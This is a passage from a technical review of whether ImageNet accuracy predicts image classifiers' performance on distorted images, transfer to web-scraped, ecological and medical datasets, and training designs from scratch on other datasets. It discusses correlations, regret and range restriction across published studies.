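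A network that has trained on a million sketches may classify sketches well without being able to generalise to unfamiliar kinds of image. This is a serious problem for a researcher studying generalisation, but it may not matter to a user who needs to classify sketches, since the network is a good choice for that task. However, its sketch result is not good evidence that it will also handle images that are rare on the web, such as scans from a particular hospital. An ImageNet score cannot show whether the sketch result comes from generalisation or from training on sketches, because it does not show what else the network trained on.

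Li and colleagues designed the LAION-C test to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale datasets. It distorts ImageNet validation pictures in six artificial ways, each at five strengths. One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with small stickers, and a third changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The classifier chooses among 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat".

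ImageNet accuracy still ranks the networks fairly well on LAION-C. The paper lists both scores for sixteen of them, and 110 of the 118 pairs with different ImageNet scores come in the same order on LAION-C. The network with the highest ImageNet score, 90.1%, scores 66.8% on LAION-C, and the best of the sixteen scores 67.5%, so the regret is 0.7 points. Much of this agreement comes from the wide range of ImageNet scores, from 77% to 90%. Among the ten networks above 85%, six of 44 pairs are in the wrong order. Networks with similar ImageNet scores can also differ widely on LAION-C. Two vision transformers (a network design that processes an image as a grid of patches) score 85.4% and 85.5% on ImageNet, but 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C.

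People also struggle with the distorted pictures. In a laboratory test, 19 participants averaged 47.0% and the best scored 55.2%, well below the leading networks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Both are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models of that kind. The best networks may score highly without seeing as people do. Li and colleagues suspect that some networks rely on scraps of background that remain visible in heavily covered pictures.

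When accuracy on clean images is close to 100%, it can be a poor guide to accuracy on distorted ones. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. Its accuracy on undistorted validation images, sorted into 16 broad classes, fell from 99.8% to 99.2%, while its average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%. Choosing between the two versions by clean accuracy would have favoured the original, which was about 30 points less accurate on the distorted images.

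## Reusing ImageNet-trained networks on other datasets

A practitioner who has labelled target images can use them to adapt an ImageNet network. This extra training can weaken the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and target accuracy, because a network that starts with weaker features may catch up. A network may also lead on ImageNet because it is better at distinctions the target task doesn't require, such as those between terrier breeds.

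### Linear probes and fine-tuning

The layers of a network before the last one turn an image x into a list of numbers h(x), its features. The last layer computes a probability for each class k from these features:

p(k | x) = exp(wₖ·h(x) + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h(x) + bⱼ),

where wₖ and bₖ are the weights for class k and the sum runs over all classes.

A linear probe keeps the pretrained feature extractor h fixed and refits only the classifier's weights w and bias b. It takes little compute because each image's features are computed only once, and its results are repeatable because the fitting problem has no local optima worse than the global one. It does well only if linear boundaries in the ImageNet features already separate the target classes.

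Fine-tuning also changes the weights inside h, so it can produce features that ImageNet classification did not require. It takes far more computation, and the result depends on the learning rate and other hyperparameters, which have to be chosen for each network and target dataset.

### Strong correlations on twelve web-scraped datasets

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) applied both procedures to 16 convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The networks scored between 71.6% and 80.8% on ImageNet. The 12 target datasets covered food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures, scenes and general objects, with 2,040 to 75,750 training images each.

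To keep the comparison fair, they retrained all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same recipe. They then tuned each network on each target dataset, choosing among 45 penalty strengths for the probe and 56 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) for fine-tuning. Finally, they converted the target accuracies to log odds, averaged them over the 12 datasets and correlated the average with ImageNet accuracy.

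| Use of the network | Pearson r | Spearman ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, retrained networks | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning, retrained networks | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Linear probe, publicly released networks | 0.37 | 0.48 |

When they kept only the designs and trained them from random weights, r was 0.55.

The two high correlations are for accuracy averaged over 12 datasets, and averaging cancels much of the scatter on individual datasets. The paper lists every score, so the correlation can also be computed for each dataset. After fine-tuning, accuracy correlates with ImageNet accuracy at 0.95 on CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 classes) and 0.88 on birds, but only at about 0.5 on cars and on aircraft. The slopes also differ, with each additional point on ImageNet associated with 0.9 more points on birds, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on cars.

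Training on ImageNet first also added little accuracy on cars and aircraft. The best network scored 93.3% on cars after fine-tuning and 92.7% with no ImageNet training. On aircraft, the two figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has ten classes of car, such as "sports car", while the car dataset has 196 combinations of make, model and year.

The results support using ImageNet accuracy to choose a single network. NASNet-A Large had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the retrained networks. When fine-tuned, it scored on average 1.0 point below the best network for each dataset, and the largest gap was 3.8 points, on textures. With linear probes, the average gap was 0.9 points.

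### Training choices that help ImageNet and harm the features

The last row of the table is closer to what most practitioners do, since few people retrain 16 networks on ImageNet before picking one. Kornblith and colleagues had in fact begun with public networks, and the low correlation surprised them. They traced it to four choices in the published training recipes:

- label smoothing, which trains the network towards a little less than full confidence in the correct class;
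- dropout, which switches off random features during training;
- an auxiliary head, an extra classifier attached partway through the network while it trains;
- the omission of a scale parameter from batch normalisation, a step that standardises the numbers passing between layers.

These choices moved ImageNet accuracy by about a point or less. Inception-ResNet v2, for example, reached 81.4% with smoothing, dropout and the extra head, and 80.3% without them. But for linear probes, the best and worst settings differed about as much as the strongest and weakest of the 16 designs.

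Choosing a public network by its published ImageNet score could therefore be a serious mistake. Among the public networks, the one with the best fixed features on average was a ResNet-152 that scored 76.8% on ImageNet, almost six points below NASNet-A Large at 82.7%. The best retrained network did better than the ResNet-152, with average log odds of 1.58 against 1.35, which correspond to accuracies of about 83% and 79%.

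Fine-tuning made up for most of this damage, because it can change the features. Removing label smoothing and restoring the scale parameter still helped, but much less, and dropout and the extra head sometimes improved results if they stayed on during fine-tuning. So an ImageNet score is a safer guide for a user who will fine-tune than for one who will fit a probe, unless all the candidate networks were trained the same way.

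### Six datasets from outside the web

All 12 of those target datasets came mostly from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google, much as ImageNet did. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, asked whether the pattern survives on images that people collected for a practical purpose. They chose six datasets:

- camera-trap photographs of 15 kinds of animal;
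- photographs of the retina, graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease;
- microscope images of proteins in human cells, with 28 possible labels, several of which may apply at once;
- photographs of skin lesions, some of them melanomas;
- photographs of cassava leaves, healthy or with one of four diseases;
- satellite images of ten types of land use, known as EuroSAT.

They fine-tuned 19 networks, including three vision transformers, on each dataset. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 56.5% (AlexNet) to 83.4% (EfficientNet B4). For each network and dataset, they searched a grid of 60 combinations of optimiser, learning-rate schedule, learning rate and weight decay, so a low score was unlikely to come from settings better suited to another network.

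Across all 19 networks, the trend looks positive on every dataset, but most of the gain comes from the weakest networks. The table covers the 14 networks above 70% on ImageNet, the ones a user would consider. Fang and colleagues report the correlations and slopes, and the last three columns are calculated from their full list of scores. All scores range from 0 to 100, so a slope of 0.11 means one more point on ImageNet goes with 0.11 more points on the target dataset.

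| Target | r | Slope | Best score | Score of EfficientNet B4 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps (accuracy) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 78.5 | 73.5 | 5.0 |
| Eye disease (weighted kappa) | 0.06 | 0.01 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 0.9 |
| Proteins (macro F1) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 0.7 |
| Melanoma (AUC) | 0.44 | 0.05 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 0.8 |
| Cassava leaves (accuracy) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 0.6 |
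| Satellite images (accuracy) | 0.05 | 0.00 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 0.6 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement with the doctors' grades and penalises an error by the square of its distance from the right grade. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each label, then averages over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion.

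Old designs did surprisingly well. VGG-16, a 2014 design with 73.4% accuracy on ImageNet, came second of the 19 on camera traps, and the smaller VGG-13 came first on cassava leaves. EfficientNet B4, the ImageNet winner, only matched the average of the 14 networks on camera traps, so choosing by ImageNet accuracy was no better there than choosing at random. On satellite images it had the lowest score of the 14. The regret from choosing by ImageNet accuracy was still under one point on five of the six datasets, because the strong networks had similar scores.

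### How firm the slopes are

The slopes are better evidence here than the correlations because range restriction affects them less, and they also suggest a real difference from the earlier study. The 16 networks of Kornblith and colleagues gave much higher correlations, even though they span a narrower range of ImageNet accuracy than these 14 (a standard deviation of 2.9 points against 3.9). Fang and colleagues also ran 16 of their networks on CIFAR-10 with their own procedure and again found a strong relation. Neither the selection of strong networks nor the tuning procedure can therefore explain the weak trends.

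Each slope is estimated from only fourteen networks, so it is uncertain. The correlations and slopes in the table imply 95% intervals of roughly −0.3 to 0.5 for camera traps and −0.4 to 1.0 for proteins. The data for both are consistent with no relation, and the protein data are also consistent with a slope as steep as the one for birds. The intervals for eye disease, melanoma and cassava leaves are much narrower, and slopes much above 0.1 are unlikely.

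A few networks can change the slope considerably. When Fang and colleagues later added Swin Base (83.6% on ImageNet) and CAFormer B36 (85.5%), the slope rose from 0.11 to 0.28 on camera traps and from 0.29 to 0.39 on proteins, but stayed at or below 0.08 on the other four datasets. The flat result on those four is therefore more reliable than any exact slope for camera traps or proteins.

### Was there anything left to gain?

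A flat line may only reflect a ceiling effect. Fang and colleagues guarded against this by taking four of their datasets from Kaggle, a prediction contest website, where the leading entries indicate how high a score is possible.

The check is most informative for eye disease. The winning entry, which combined the predictions of several networks, scored 0.936 on the contest's hidden test images. One of those networks, an Inception-ResNet v2, scored 0.927 alone. Fang and colleagues submitted a network of the same design, trained with larger images, stronger augmentation (changes of colour and geometry) and photographs from an earlier contest, and it scored 0.896. A ResNet-50 trained the same way also scored 0.896, and a ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored 0.890. The stronger augmentation alone raised the score by about 0.03. The winning entry showed that higher scores were possible,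 but Fang and colleagues did not get closer to them by using designs that do better on ImageNet.

The other contests give weaker evidence. The cassava winner got 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8% from three very different networks and 91.3% by combining them, which proves only that some of a single network's errors are avoidable. In the protein contest, competitors beat Fang and colleagues' scores using extra data, more augmentation, ensembles and other techniques. The winner built on a single DenseNet-121 and used metric learning, which trains a network to give related images similar features. The top two melanoma entries combined ensembles with varied augmentation. EuroSAT had no such contest, and Fang and colleagues accept that accuracy there may be close to its limit.

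### Augmentation and web-scale pre-training

A researcher can also raise a network's ImageNet score without changing its design. Fang and colleagues took three ResNet-50 networks that differed in the augmentation used during ImageNet training. One was trained with only cropping and flipping, one with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of a picture, and one with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions.

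Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with AugMix raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5% but lowered its camera-trap accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning from 72.0% to 71.6%. RandAugment raised both, to 78.8% and 72.9%. Applying RandAugment only during fine-tuning instead raised the ResNet-50's camera-trap accuracy further, to 73.6%, but did little for two transformers already trained on ImageNet with RandAugment. Differences of half a point may be chance, but the benefits of the two augmentation methods clearly did not transfer equally.

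Changing the pre-training data had larger effects. The largest CLIP network, trained on captioned images from the web, scores 85.4% on ImageNet after training on ImageNet labels. After fine-tuning, it beat all 19 ImageNet networks on all six target datasets, by 4.7 points on camera traps and by about a point or less on the others. It is also larger and takes larger images than most of them, so comparing networks of the same design is fairer.

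| Design | Pre-training | ImageNet | Camera traps | Proteins | Cassava | Eye disease | Melanoma | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 74.0 | 67.2 | 87.8 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 73.3 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 87.9 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 98.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 78.7 | 72.1 | 58.5 | 86.6 | 92.6 | 96.0 | 99.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 80.2 | 77.8 | 63.7 | 87.8 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 99.2 |

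With both designs, CLIP's data helped on camera traps, proteins and cassava leaves, but it made no difference or hurt slightly on eye disease and satellite images. The CLIP version of ResNet-50 is nearly three points worse on ImageNet but more than three points better on proteins, so ImageNet scores can rank even two networks of identical design in the wrong order for another dataset.

The regret from choosing the ImageNet winner also depends on which networks are compared. Among the 19 networks and six CLIP networks, the largest CLIP network has the highest ImageNet accuracy and is the best on every target, so the regret is zero. Adding CAFormer B36 and Swin Base makes CAFormer the ImageNet winner by 0.1 points, and the regret rises to 3.8 points on camera traps and 4.3 on proteins.

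### Nine ecology tasks

Most of the networks in these studies are now old. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 newer vision transformers from 11 families, trained on labelled, captioned or unlabelled images. The networks were tested on nine ecology tasks, including identifying fungi, pressed plants and plankton, recognising individual beluga whales and classifying animal behaviour in drone video. Stevens fitted linear probes and averaged the scores across the tasks.

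ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in the average score (R² = 0.34), and Spearman's ρ was 0.55. Among networks above 75% on ImageNet, ρ was 0.42. The 95% intervals are 0.45 to 0.64 for all networks and 0.15 to 0.65 for the stronger ones, so the fall could be chance. (Another passage of the paper puts the same fall at 0.82 to 0.55, without intervals.)

Stevens converts these correlations into the share of pairs in which the network with the higher ImageNet score does worse on BioBench, and arrives at about 22% overall and 30% above the threshold. The conversion uses ½(1 − ρ), but that formula holds for Kendall's τ, not Spearman's ρ. If both scores follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation r, then

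ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2) and τ = (2/π) arcsin(r).

A ρ of 0.55 gives r ≈ 0.57 and τ ≈ 0.38, so about 31% of pairs are in the wrong order. A ρ of 0.42 gives r ≈ 0.44 and τ ≈ 0.29, so about 36% are. Under that assumption, ImageNet accuracy predicts ecology results less well than one would infer from the paper's own percentages.

Range restriction, however, can account for all of the drop in correlation above 75%. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, r falls from 0.57 to 0.44 when the spread of ImageNet scores shrinks to 70% of its original width. The actual narrowing was probably much greater. Among the leading networks of the 11 families, ImageNet scores run from 34% to 89% with a standard deviation of 21 points, and for the six above 75% the standard deviation is 3 points. Narrowing on that scale would by itself reduce r to about 0.1. The correlation held up better than a constant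 linear trend would predict, so BioBench gives no good reason to think that the relation breaks down at 75%. A user choosing among strong networks still faces the 36%, whatever its cause.

Regret and correlation again lead to different conclusions. SigLIP 2, trained on captioned pictures, has both the highest ImageNet score among the family leaders (88.9%) and the highest average on BioBench (43.5). Someone who needed one network for all nine tasks would therefore have lost nothing by choosing the leader with the best ImageNet score. On individual tasks, SigLIP 2 scored an average of 4.2 points below the best network for each task. The gap was 12 points on fungi, where the best network was BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of living things and scores 80.0% on ImageNet. Even BioTrove, a smaller biological network that scores 45.3% on ImageNet, beat SigLIP 2 on fungi.

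The beluga whale and plankton tasks add almost nothing to these comparisons because the networks' scores are all close to the minimum, a problem similar to that of tasks where scores are all close to the maximum. No family leader scored above 10 on beluga whales or above 5 on plankton. Stevens also notes that probes understate what fine-tuning could achieve.

### Medical images

In an often-quoted counterexample from medical imaging, *CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned 16 ImageNet networks on more than 200,000 chest X-rays and found almost no correlation (ρ = 0.06) between ImageNet accuracy and average AUC over six diagnostic labels. But the AUCs ran only from 0.853 to 0.866, a gap of 0.013, and each was uncertain by about ±0.013, so sampling noise alone could have changed the networks' ranking. The result is better evidence that the choice among these networks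 hardly mattered than that ImageNet accuracy fails to predict performance on X-rays.

Recent results on other medical images look similar. In *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, four networks pre-trained on ImageNet had macro F1 scores between 0.971 and 0.979, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) compared networks pre-trained on different datasets and found that the best and worst differed in AUC by 0.004 on blood cells and 0.007 on colon tissue.

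Pre-training data made a larger difference on the dental X-rays. A DenseNet-121 pre-trained on chest X-rays scored 0.937, against 0.979 for the same design pre-trained on ImageNet. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) found that pre-training on the same kind of scan as the target improved results, while pre-training on a different kind of medical scan, which can have little in common with the target, could give worse results than pre-training on ImageNet.

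Training on far more photographs than ImageNet contains does not guarantee good transfer to other kinds of image. DINOv3 is a family of vision transformers trained on 1.7 billion images by self-supervision, without human labels. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used its features on X-rays, endoscopy frames, CT scans and other medical images. It beat some specialised medical networks but did poorly on pathology slides, electron microscopy and PET scans, and its larger versions were not reliably better than its smaller ones. Higher image resolution did not help consistently either. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), doubling the image width from 512 to 1,024 pixels changed AUC by between −0.4 and +0.7 points and multiplied training time by 3.5 to 6.7.

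Newer pre-training is not always better, either. *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025) compared vision transformers on five medical datasets and found that ordinary training on labelled images beat both an open version of CLIP and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

The ranking of networks can also depend on the performance measure, so a claim that ImageNet accuracy predicts medical performance needs to specify the measure. In the melanoma dataset of Fang and colleagues, only 8.8% of lesions are malignant, so a network that called every lesion harmless would be 91.2% accurate. The networks followed their ImageNet order fairly closely in accuracy but less closely in AUC, the more meaningful score for this task. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) found the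 same problem when comparing pre-training datasets. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 from each of a dozen sources on eight medical targets, tuning it once for accuracy and once for AUC, and the order of the sources changed with the measure.

### Explanations for the weak cases

Saturation explains the flat results on the satellite images, blood cells and dental X-rays, where every strong network is close to the limit. It does not explain the results on eye disease, where the contest entries left clear room for improvement, or on camera traps, where the 14 strong networks ranged from 69% to 79%.

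Model size is a less promising candidate. The VGG networks, which did so well for Fang and colleagues, have over 130 million parameters (adjustable weights), more than any other network in that comparison. But ConvNeXt-tiny, with 29 million, came first on camera traps, eye disease and melanoma, and size did not predict target scores well across the whole set of networks. Ke and colleagues found that larger networks tended to do better on chest X-rays (ρ = 0.56), but an elevenfold increase in size raised AUC by less than 0.005.

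The granularity of the classes has a clearer effect. In *One Network Doesn't Rule Them All*, Girish, Dey and colleagues (2022) built 69 ResNet variants that differed in depth, width and block structure. They trained them all on unlabelled ImageNet pictures, with a method that rewards similar features for two altered copies of the same picture and different features for different pictures. They then compared linear probes on ImageNet with those on other datasets.

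| Target | Overlap with ImageNet's classes | ρ with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | About 90 of its 100 classes | 0.80 |
| Dog breeds | All 120 breeds | 0.77 |
| Flowers | 2 flower classes in ImageNet | 0.35 |
| Aircraft | 4 aircraft classes in ImageNet | −0.24 |
| Cars | 10 car classes in ImageNet | −0.29 |

All five target datasets contain everyday photographs, so an unusual image source cannot explain why their agreement with ImageNet varies. Agreement falls as class overlap with ImageNet shrinks. However, shared classes do not guarantee agreement. Among 47 variants of MobileNet, a compact design, ρ was only 0.23 even on CIFAR-100.

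ImageNet accuracy can also track accuracy on datasets that share few classes with ImageNet. In Kornblith and colleagues' results, the accuracy of linear probes on cars correlates with ImageNet accuracy at 0.92, and each additional point on ImageNet goes with 1.7 more points on cars. Their networks came from several generations of design and were trained with labels, whereas Girish and colleagues compared closely related networks trained without labels. One reading is that major advances in design also improve features for unfamiliar classes, while small changes in depth or width that suit ImageNet may not. Fine-tuning narrows the gaps between networks, reducing the slope for cars from 1.7 to 0.2, perhaps because 8,144 labelled cars are enough for weaker networks to learn what they lacked.

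Fang and colleagues favour the image source as the explanation. They conjecture that a large enough network trained on enough web data will do well on any web-scraped dataset, because both sets of images come from the web, but that nothing ensures this for images from camera traps or microscopes. As a rough test, they measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the mean and spread of an ImageNet-trained network's features on two sets of images. The six real-world datasets scored between 152 and 231, and most of the web-scraped ones scored between 40 and 144.

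Distance from ImageNet separates the web-scraped datasets from the real-world ones fairly well, although Aircraft, which is web-scraped, lies at 183, farther away than the camera-trap, cassava-leaf or satellite images. Distance does not predict the slopes. Among the real-world datasets, the protein images are the farthest from ImageNet and have the steepest slope, while the satellite images are the nearest and have a slope of zero. Fang and colleagues call the distance only a proxy.

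Matching the image source may also not be enough. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a network pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of prostate MRI scans. Fine-tuning it for distortion correction, a related task on the same kind of scan, brought large gains over a specialised network. But for grading the suspicion of cancer, the pre-trained network scored 0.634, compared with 0.620 for the same design trained from scratch. The study covers only five tasks, but its results suggest that the pre-training task matters as well as the images.

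A regression by Fang and colleagues provides the best evidence that real-world datasets share something ImageNet accuracy doesn't capture. For each dataset, they predicted the scores of the 19 networks from ImageNet accuracy alone, and then from ImageNet accuracy together with each network's average on the other five datasets. Adding this average reduced the unexplained variation by more than chance would on five of the six datasets, according to an F-test. For eye disease, it removed about two thirds of the variation that ImageNet accuracy left unexplained. Adding ImageNet accuracy to a regression that already used the average improved the predictions significantly only for eye disease and melanoma.

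Rank correlations show the same pattern. Accuracy on cassava leaves had a ρ of 0.52 with ImageNet accuracy and 0.89 with the average of the other five datasets. For eye disease the figures were 0.30 and 0.72. Satellite images were the exception, at 0.47 and 0.30, perhaps because differences between scores near 99% are mostly noise. Leaves, retinas and camera-trap photos look nothing alike, so it is odd that results on them agree more with one another than with ImageNet. Part of the agreement may come from the experiment itself, because the same team fine-tuned every network with the same grid of settings and nearly the same simple augmentation. A network that suited this recipe would have scored higher on all six datasets.

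## Training the same design from scratch on another dataset

Kornblith and colleagues also trained their 16 designs from random weights, so that only the design carried over from ImageNet. In this setting, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the target datasets was only 0.55. Two later studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether the best design on ImageNet is also the best on other datasets.

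### 500 designs of similar cost

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2022), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, randomly sampled 500 convolutional networks from a family called AnyNetX. Each network has four stages, and each stage repeats one type of block. The networks differ in the number of blocks per stage (depth), the number of channels per block (width) and two settings inside the block. The sample includes only networks that need 360 to 400 million operations per image, about a thirtieth of what ResNet-152 needs, so that no design would perform better just because it was larger.

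They trained all 500 networks from random weights on ImageNet and on each of eight other datasets, then computed Spearman's ρ between the error rates on ImageNet and those on each other dataset. For the last column of the table, they replaced ImageNet with a subset of it that has roughly as many classes as the target dataset.

| Target | Images | Classes | ρ with ImageNet | ρ with the closest subset |
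|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects (museum beetles) | 63,000 | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 10,000 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 43,000 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 60,000 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete (cracked or intact) | 40,000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 60,000 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural (outdoor scenes) | 25,000 | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
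| Powerline (power line or none) | 8,000 | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, ranking networks by ImageNet performance puts about 8% of pairs in the wrong order for Insects and about 65% for Powerline. With 500 networks, chance cannot plausibly explain Powerline's ρ of −0.44. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that choosing a design by its ImageNet performance gives worse results than random search for Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-10. The correlation for CIFAR-10 is too weak to give that conclusion much support, although their plots show that some of the best designs on ImageNet perform very badly on all three datasets.

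The zero for Concrete is probably a ceiling effect, since every network made errors on less than about 0.5% of its images.

Image source does not explain the pattern. The rankings of designs on pinned museum beetles and on close-ups of skin agree with the ImageNet ranking better than the ranking on ordinary outdoor scenes does, even though the beetle and skin images look unlike most ImageNet pictures. This counts against extending Fang and colleagues' conjecture about web-scraped images from fine-tuned networks to networks trained from scratch.

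### The number of classes

Of the eight targets, Insects has the strongest agreement with ImageNet and the most classes. To test whether class count matters, Tuggener and colleagues made smaller versions of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen classes and trained the 500 networks on each. The ranking on 100 classes was almost the same as on all 1,000. Agreement with the full ImageNet ranking weakened as the number of classes fell, and there was almost none with two classes.

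Some of that loss is probably measurement noise. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a two-class test has only 100, and at an error rate of 10% its standard error is 3 percentage points. But noise cannot explain why the smaller subsets predicted the other datasets better. Matching the number of classes raised the average ρ over the eight targets from 0.19 to 0.50, with the largest gains on Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-10. It fell only on Insects, where agreement was already almost perfect, and the drop was slight.

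Removing classes also removes images, so Tuggener and colleagues ran a control that kept all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each, making the dataset about as small as the ten-class version. Its ranking of networks agreed with the rankings on CIFAR-10, Natural and Powerline a little better than full ImageNet's did, but much less well than the ten-class ranking did. The researchers attribute most of the ten-class version's better agreement to its having fewer classes. The control may understate the effect of size, because networks learn little about 1,000 classes from ten images each, which makes their ranking noisy.

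Depth accounts for part of the change in ranking. On full ImageNet, deeper networks tended to have slightly lower error (the correlation between total depth and error was −0.21). On the ImageNet subsets they tended to have higher error, with correlations of 0.25 for ten classes, 0.51 for five and 0.43 for two. Wider networks tended to have lower error throughout, but the correlation weakened from −0.51 on all 1,000 classes to −0.18 on two. The best ImageNet networks had at least ten blocks in total, while the best on Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100 had fewer than ten. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so the number of classes alone does not determine the best depth.

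Cao, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Class Arena*, found a similar effect in ResNets of several sizes. When tested on a few ImageNet classes, larger networks did better if they had been trained on all 1,000 classes, but had no reliable advantage if they had been trained only on the classes in the test. Subsets with fewer classes also had fewer images, so the result supports the class-count explanation but doesn't separate it from the effect of dataset size.

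### Short training and a single recipe

Tuggener and colleagues rule out overfitting as the reason deep networks failed on small datasets. An overfitted network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones, but on Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100 the deeper networks had higher error on the training images too.

The rankings may partly measure how quickly a design learns under one training recipe. All the networks used the same basic recipe, with random cropping and flipping as the only augmentation, and they trained for 10 passes through ImageNet and 20 or 30 through the other datasets. Twenty passes through Powerline come to at most 160,000 images, about an eightieth of the number used to train each network on ImageNet. Tuning the learning rate or training for longer might change the order.

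The published checks reduce this doubt somewhat. On CIFAR-10, training for 200 passes instead of 30 cut the lowest error from about 18% to under 10%, and the correlation with ImageNet changed little. For Powerline and Natural, Tuggener and colleagues trained the five best and five worst networks for five times as long and saw little change in order. But networks from opposite ends of a ranking are the least likely to change places, so this check is weak evidence about the order of the 490 in between. They also trained two CIFAR-10 designs 250 times each from different random starts. The two designs' errors differed by about 2.6 points and hardly overlapped, so luck in training does not explain the larger gaps between designs.

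### Adding ImageNet pre-training

Most people with 8,000 images would start from pre-trained weights. Tuggener and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on every target except Concrete, starting each network from its own ImageNet weights. Correlation with ImageNet rose most on the datasets where pre-training reduced errors most. Accuracy improved drastically on Natural and Powerline, which had the strongest negative correlations without pre-training, and their correlations rose sharply. Powerline's could rise only to about zero, because nearly every network now had a very low error rate. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pre-training helped less and the correlations changed little.

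The paper treats this as pre-training masking the differences between designs. This helps users in practice, because differences that pre-training removes no longer reduce accuracy. The negative correlations are a warning mainly for people who cannot use pre-trained weights, for example because their images come from an unusual sensor or their device needs a design that nobody has pre-trained.

### ImageNot

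In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have developed the same designs if they had spent the 2010s working on a different dataset. They built one that matches ImageNet in scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but differs in most other ways. The classes are WordNet nouns that do not appear in ImageNet, and they are mostly unrelated to one another, whereas ImageNet includes many dog breeds. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt used a language model to compare each caption with the dictionary definition of a class, and kept the pictures whose captions were closest. Nobody checked the labels, and many are wrong.

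They then trained six landmark designs on ImageNot from random weights: AlexNet, VGG19, DenseNet161, ResNet152, ConvNeXt-L and EfficientNetV2-L. All six ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A linear fit of ImageNot accuracy against ImageNet accuracy had an adjusted R² of 0.98.

Accuracy runs from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. Salaudeen and Hardt measure relative gains by dividing each accuracy by AlexNet's, and these gains are similar on the two datasets. The best design is about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. Noisy labels can produce lower accuracies with similar relative gains. If a fraction q of the test labels is wrong at random, a network that would score a on clean labels scores about (1 − q)a, and the factor 1 − q cancels when one score is divided by another.

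Researchers who know the expected ranking could reproduce it unintentionally by tuning a network until it reaches its usual place. Salaudeen and Hardt therefore fixed the tuning rules in advance. They could adjust only the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay. Every design got the same range of settings and the same number of runs, and they could widen the range only if some design failed to train at all. Tuning was necessary because designs developed for ImageNet did not readily train well on ImageNot. The result therefore supports reusing a design with newly tuned settings, which is a weaker claim than that the design and its settings both carry over.

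### How both results can hold

The two studies overlap on CIFAR-10, where Tuggener and colleagues found a ρ of −0.10. Salaudeen and Hardt trained their six designs on it from scratch and found the same order as on ImageNet, except for changes between designs whose error bars overlapped. CIFAR-10 has ten classes in both studies, so the number of classes cannot explain the disagreement, which is probably due to the choice of designs.

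AlexNet and ConvNeXt-L are ten years of research apart. The designs between them introduced changes that made networks easier to train in general, such as ResNet's residual connections, which let a signal skip past a block. The 500 AnyNetX networks all have residual connections and batch normalisation, and all need about the same amount of compute to run. Sampling within that family therefore leaves out most of the differences between generations of designs. The networks differ mainly in how they divide a fixed amount of compute between depth and width.

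A small invented model shows how this can reverse a correlation. Suppose a design scores g + a on ImageNet and g − a on a target with few classes. Here g is general quality, which helps on both datasets, and a is a feature such as extra depth that helps on ImageNet and hurts on the target. If g and a are independent, the correlation between the two scores is

r = (Var(g) − Var(a)) / (Var(g) + Var(a)).

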